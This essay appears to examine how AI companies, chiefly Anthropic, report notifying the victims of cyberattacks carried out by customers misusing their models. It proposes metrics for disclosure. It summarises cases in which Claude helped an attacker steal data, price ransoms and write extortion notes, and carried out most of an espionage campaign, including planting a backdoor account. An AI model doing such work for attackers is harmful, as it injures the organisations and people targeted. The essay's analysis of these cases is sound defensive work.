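No law requires AI companies to publish how they treat the victims of their customers, so the public depends on what companies choose to disclose in their threat reports. Anthropic has published the most detailed ones, with editions for March, August and November 2025 and September 2026. In the intrusion cases they describe, attackers using Claude broke into, tried to break into or planned to attack roughly 190 organisations. Anthropic doesn't state in any of these cases how many victims it notified.

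Anthropic may have notified every victim and seen no reason to mention it, but outsiders can't tell from these reports whether a company notifies victims carefully or hardly at all.

### The extortion campaign of August 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and blackmail them. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including a defence contractor, a financial institution, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

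The criminal copied victims' files and threatened to publish them, rather than locking them as ransomware does. The files included Social Security numbers, bank details, patient records and documents covered by American arms export rules. Claude read the victims' financial records to work out how much each could pay, then wrote ransom notes that appeared on the victims' machines. The demands, in Bitcoin, ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000, and victims had 48 to 72 hours to pay. Claude also drew up fallback plans, such as selling the data or blackmailing individuals whose records it contained.

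Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a classifier to catch similar activity, and shared technical indicators with "key partners". Its shorter public summary, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), describes the recipients as "relevant authorities". According to Field's *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat* (2025), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, confirmed that the company had informed the appropriate government agencies about every case in the August report. Neither the full report nor the summary mentions telling the 17 organisations. Gizmodo's *Chatbot’s Crime Spree Used AI to Grab Bank Details, Social Security Numbers* reports that Anthropic also declined to name them all.

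A notice from Anthropic could have helped victims even though the ransom note also told them about the attack. The note came at the end of the attack, so an organisation whose files the criminal was still copying would not have seen one. Organisations that had seen the note had two or three days to decide whether to pay a criminal who might be exaggerating, and Anthropic's records could have helped show which files had really left the network. To help with that decision, a notice would have had to arrive within that time. The people whom the criminal considered blackmailing had no warning unless the organisation gave them one.

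The 17 organisations may also include some that were not compromised. Anthropic wrote in the full report that the campaign "potentially" affected them, and in the summary that the criminal "targeted" them. If some of the attacks failed, fewer than 17 organisations needed a notice.

In the same report, Anthropic described a nine-month Chinese campaign that appears to have compromised major Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases. Anthropic shared intelligence with "relevant authorities" but did not say which country's. If it told only American agencies, the Vietnamese companies would have depended on those agencies to pass the warning on, as with the lists that researchers gave US-CERT in 2016.

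### The espionage campaign of November 2025

Anthropic has given a partial timeline for only one of these cases, the Chinese state-linked campaign it disclosed on 13 November 2025. Its operators chose roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at a few points to check its findings and approve the next step.

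Anthropic staff began investigating in mid-September, after one of the company's detection systems raised an alarm. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, mapped the campaign, contacted victims and worked with the authorities. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, and published its account about seven weeks later. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Congress that the company had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

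If those dates are right and the notices went out during the ten days, no victim waited more than about 24 days for notice after the group first broke in. That maximum is close to Mandiant's 2025 median for victims who heard from an outside body, and much shorter than the 83 days in the Medicare case. Anthropic deserves some credit for this, although it hasn't published the date of any notice.

Fast notification mattered because closing the group's Claude accounts didn't remove the spies from victims' systems. Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams for longer-term operations. In one example, Claude created an account in the victim's database so that the group could return, and only the victim could delete it.

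### What "as appropriate" leaves open

Anthropic wrote in the summary of its November report that it "notified affected entities as appropriate". Later in the report, it wrote that it had notified authorities and industry partners and "shared information with impacted entities where appropriate". The second wording is weaker because notifying an organisation means telling it that someone attacked it, while sharing information could mean sending a list of addresses to block.

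Neither sentence specifies which entities counted as affected. If Anthropic meant only the handful of organisations that the group broke into, it may not have notified the other 25 or so targets. A notice could have been useful to them, because Anthropic confirmed that some intrusions succeeded but didn't show that all the others failed. Its records covered only what the group did through Claude, and an organisation could have checked its own logs for any other activity.

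The phrase would also be accurate if Anthropic had not notified some of the organisations that the group entered. There could be good reasons for that. The police may have asked for a few days' delay, or a government agency may have already heard from its own country's cyber centre. But the phrase would equally fit a company that sent one email to an address that no longer worked and didn't try again. Anthropic didn't say who delivered the notices, whether a person at each organisation confirmed receipt, or whether anyone removed the intruders.

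Later versions of the statement left out the qualification. The next day, Smith (2025) wrote in *Anthropic says it ‘disrupted’ what it calls ‘the first documented case’* that the company had notified affected organisations. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025), in its 26 November letter asking Anthropic to testify, wrote that the company had reportedly "notified impacted entities". Graham also wrote "notified affected entities" in his December testimony. He may have been abbreviating, but taken literally, his sentence means that Anthropic notified every affected organisation, which is more than it had claimed in November.

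CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* similarly overstates the number of victims. It opens by reporting that the hackers breached at least 30 organisations, but 30 was roughly the number of targets. Anthropic could have prevented both errors with a sentence such as "We confirmed five intrusions and spoke to all five organisations by 25 September" (the number and date are invented).

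### Criticism over missing indicators

The November report contained no indicators of compromise, and security researchers criticised the omission within days. An organisation that Anthropic never contacted could have used a published list of the group's network addresses to search its own logs. Publishing indicators is therefore a kind of notice to victims the provider has missed.

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, argued that the attackers used off-the-shelf techniques that existing tools already detect, and that Anthropic's report had nothing defenders could act on. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the campaign but wanted to know more about which tasks AI had really sped up and how often it failed. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted an offensive security specialist who asked how a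 CERT was supposed to recognise an AI agent in its networks. The article contrasted Anthropic's report with the security firm Volexity's report from a month earlier on another suspected Chinese group using AI, which did include indicators of compromise. BleepingComputer, a security news site, asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer, according to a copy of its story in the AI Incident Database.

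In reply, Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had given the indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but hadn't wanted to share them with the general public. Graham later told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI labs.

This answers the criticism that Anthropic had nothing to show, but it doesn't help most potential victims. Other AI labs can use the indicators to find the same group on their own services. A chemical manufacturer or a ministry probably has no sharing agreement with Anthropic, and would benefit only if its security supplier had one.

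Anthropic had some reasons to be cautious about publishing the group's addresses. The group hid behind a network of relay machines, some of which could have belonged to uninvolved people, and companies might have blocked or accused them. The spies would also have learned which machines to abandon. Both problems shrink with time, and Anthropic waited seven weeks before publishing anything. By then it could have released the addresses it was sure about, with the dates on which the group used them.

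### The September 2026 report

Anthropic's next report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It lists indicators of compromise for most of the intrusion cases, including network addresses, web domains and the names of the attackers' chat groups. It lists none for a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations and stole student data from an education company.

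At the start of the report, in a statement covering every case, Anthropic wrote that it had shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but it didn't mention victims. It mentioned contact with victims in only one of the five main intrusion cases, the thefts by suspected members of the ShinyHunters group, where it wrote that it "engaged government authorities, industry partners, and victims". It didn't specify how many victims it engaged or whether they included the hacked suppliers' customers.

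| Case | Organisations counted | What Anthropic wrote about telling victims | Indicators published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion campaign, August 2025 | At least 17 "potentially" affected | Nothing | No |
| Vietnamese infrastructure, August 2025 | No count | Nothing | No |
| Chinese espionage, November 2025 | About 30 targeted, a handful entered | Notified "as appropriate" during a ten-day investigation | No, but shared privately |
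| Russian espionage, September 2026 | More than 20 targeted, at least 8 had email stolen | Nothing | Yes |
| Suspected ShinyHunters members, September 2026 | No total. About 200 customers of one supplier and thousands of another lost data. | "Engaged" victims | Yes |
| Chinese-speaking group, September 2026 | About 50 targeted, at least 3 lost data or control | Nothing | No |
| Attacks on AI companies, September 2026 | About 30 attacked in four days | Nothing | Yes |
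| Hacktivist, September 2026 | 42 targeted, at least 14 entered | Nothing | Yes |

The table has no columns for how Anthropic contacted victims or how they responded because Anthropic reported neither in any case. The ten-day investigation is the only information about how quickly Anthropic notified them.

The hacktivist case shows how failing to notify victims could harm them. A single French-speaking attacker stole data from European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and from their software suppliers. One theft took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and another took student applications, some from minors. The attacker then built a dark web search engine that let anyone search by name for people connected with a political movement. Those people needed to be told, and the hacked organisations were the obvious ones to tell them.

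The attacker had also tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would let the attacker back in. An organisation that discovered the break-in on its own might well have restored its backups first. Anthropic had seen the tampering, so a short warning from the company could have prevented this mistake.

Some of the victims were Anthropic's own customers. The hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, mixing the attack traffic with the owners' own. Another attacker used one stolen key for about three weeks. These owners should have been the easiest victims in the report to contact, because Anthropic had their account details, but it didn't say whether it had told them. It advised all organisations to protect AI keys as carefully as their other production credentials.

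Some victims were much harder to reach. The Russian group broke into at least three companies that ran guest Wi-Fi for hotels and used that access to direct guests' devices to its own servers. Anthropic probably didn't have the guests' contact details, but the Wi-Fi companies or the hotels might have. Microsoft published a report on this method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's, so guests and hotels could have learned of the danger from it.

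Press coverage again counted targets as victims. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) said the Russian campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's figure included organisations that appeared only in the group's plans.

### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

Many threat reports describe misuse that hasn't yet produced a known victim. According to The Stack, OpenAI's October 2025 report on malicious uses of its models includes attackers who built basic prototypes of software for controlling hacked computers. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in January 2025 that state-backed hackers mainly used its Gemini models for research, translation and help with code. A provider that sees someone writing malware often can't tell who the target is.

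A provider may have people to notify even when it can't confirm a compromise. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (March 2025) describes a customer who was collecting leaked usernames and passwords for security cameras. Anthropic banned the account but couldn't confirm that the customer had broken into any camera. The passwords had already leaked, though, so their owners needed to change them whether or not this customer succeeded. If Anthropic's logs included the cameras' addresses, it could have passed them to Shadowserver or the manufacturers as a vulnerability notification.

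Attackers' targets are often Google or Microsoft customers because the companies' email and office software is so widely used. Anthropic usually lacks this advantage in notifying victims. Google has shown Gmail users warnings about state-backed attacks since 2012, and Microsoft routinely states in its reports on state hackers that it has directly notified the customers they targeted. Those statements are clearer than "as appropriate", but they seldom include how many customers read or acted on the warning.

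OpenAI and Anthropic have both published more about notifying victims of intrusions by their own agents than about notifying victims of intrusions by their customers. This is understandable, since a company that caused an intrusion has to account for it. But a hospital whose patient records are stolen needs a notice just as much whether a criminal took them or an agent did so during a test run.

### Why companies say little

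Companies can most easily cite victims' privacy as a reason for not publishing more. Naming a hacked hospital may expose it to lawsuits and alert other criminals that it is vulnerable. The hospital should usually decide when to go public, and Anthropic was right not to list the 17 organisations. Privacy is a weak reason to withhold totals, though, since CISA and Britain's NCSC have both published how many warnings they sent without identifying the recipients.

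A small total can identify a victim if it comes with too much detail, such as "one children's hospital in Norway, in March". But Anthropic's case descriptions already reveal more than a total would. In September 2026 it described a North African government technology authority that had lost more than 300,000 national identity records. There can't be many such authorities, and people in the region may well be able to guess which one it was. Adding that Anthropic had notified the authority wouldn't have made it easier to identify.

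Attackers also read threat reports. If a spy breaks into eight organisations and reads that the provider found five, the spy learns that three intrusions remain undiscovered. This may be why Anthropic wrote "a handful". A provider can avoid the problem by publishing one total for all its cases over six months, which hides the number for any single campaign.

Police may ask a company not to discuss an investigation, and communications law may restrict what it reveals from a customer's conversations, but neither is likely to stop it from publishing a half-yearly total of victim notifications.

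Companies also have less creditable reasons to leave out dates. Someone who knows when a provider found an intrusion and when it told the victim can calculate the delay, and may use it in court. OpenAI received heavy criticism after the dates in the Medicare case became public. No provider has said it withholds dates to avoid such scrutiny, but the incentive is clear, and it is strongest for companies that notify victims slowly.

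### Figures that providers could publish

The notification experiments show what a fuller record would contain, because the researchers published even embarrassing results. The table compares some of those figures with Anthropic's threat reports and suggests an equivalent for AI companies.

| Figure | Example from the experiments | In Anthropic's threat reports | What a provider could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
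| Intended recipients | 35,832 websites in the 2016 study by Stock and colleagues | Targets in most cases, intrusions in some | Organisations that a person confirmed from the log as victims |
| Reach rate | 8.1% of WordPress sites confirmed receipt through their WHOIS contact | None | Share of victims where a named person confirmed receipt |
| Response rate | 685 replies in Li's experiment, 530 of them automatic | None | Share that replied, without automatic replies, and how many disputed the notice |
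| Remediation rate | 25.8% of notified WordPress sites fixed | None | Share that reported cancelling stolen credentials within 14 days |
| Control group | 23.3% of WordPress sites fixed without a notice | None | Share that had already found the intruder |
| Speed | Repairs counted from the day the notices went out | One ten-day investigation | Median days from confirming the intrusion to speaking to the victim |

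Instead of using a control group, a provider can ask each victim whether it already knew about the intrusion. The answers would show how often notices told victims something new, but they are an imperfect substitute because some victims who didn't know would soon have found the intruder themselves.

Providers should publish the counts behind any percentage, because the choice of denominator can change the result a great deal. In an invented example, a provider finds 60 apparent victims in six months and reaches a person at 45 of them. Five of those 45 reply that the supposed attack was a security test they had ordered, and 30 of the other 40 cancel the stolen passwords within two weeks. The provider could accurately report a remediation rate of 75% (30 of 40). But if the 15 organisations that never answered were all real victims, the rate is 55% (30 of 55). Readers who saw only the 75% would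 not know that the provider had failed to reach a quarter of the apparent victims.

The record should also include the 5 security tests. If the number of such tests rose from one report to the next, that would suggest the provider was sending notices on weaker evidence.

Providers could also learn which kind of notice works without withholding notice from any victim. When several cases are equally urgent and there aren't enough callers, a provider can phone the victims in random order, then compare those it phoned on the first day with those it had only emailed by then. Most providers would take years to collect enough cases for a reliable comparison, but several could pool their results through a neutral body such as a CERT. A pooled total would also make it harder for an attacker to work out which of its victims a particular company had found.
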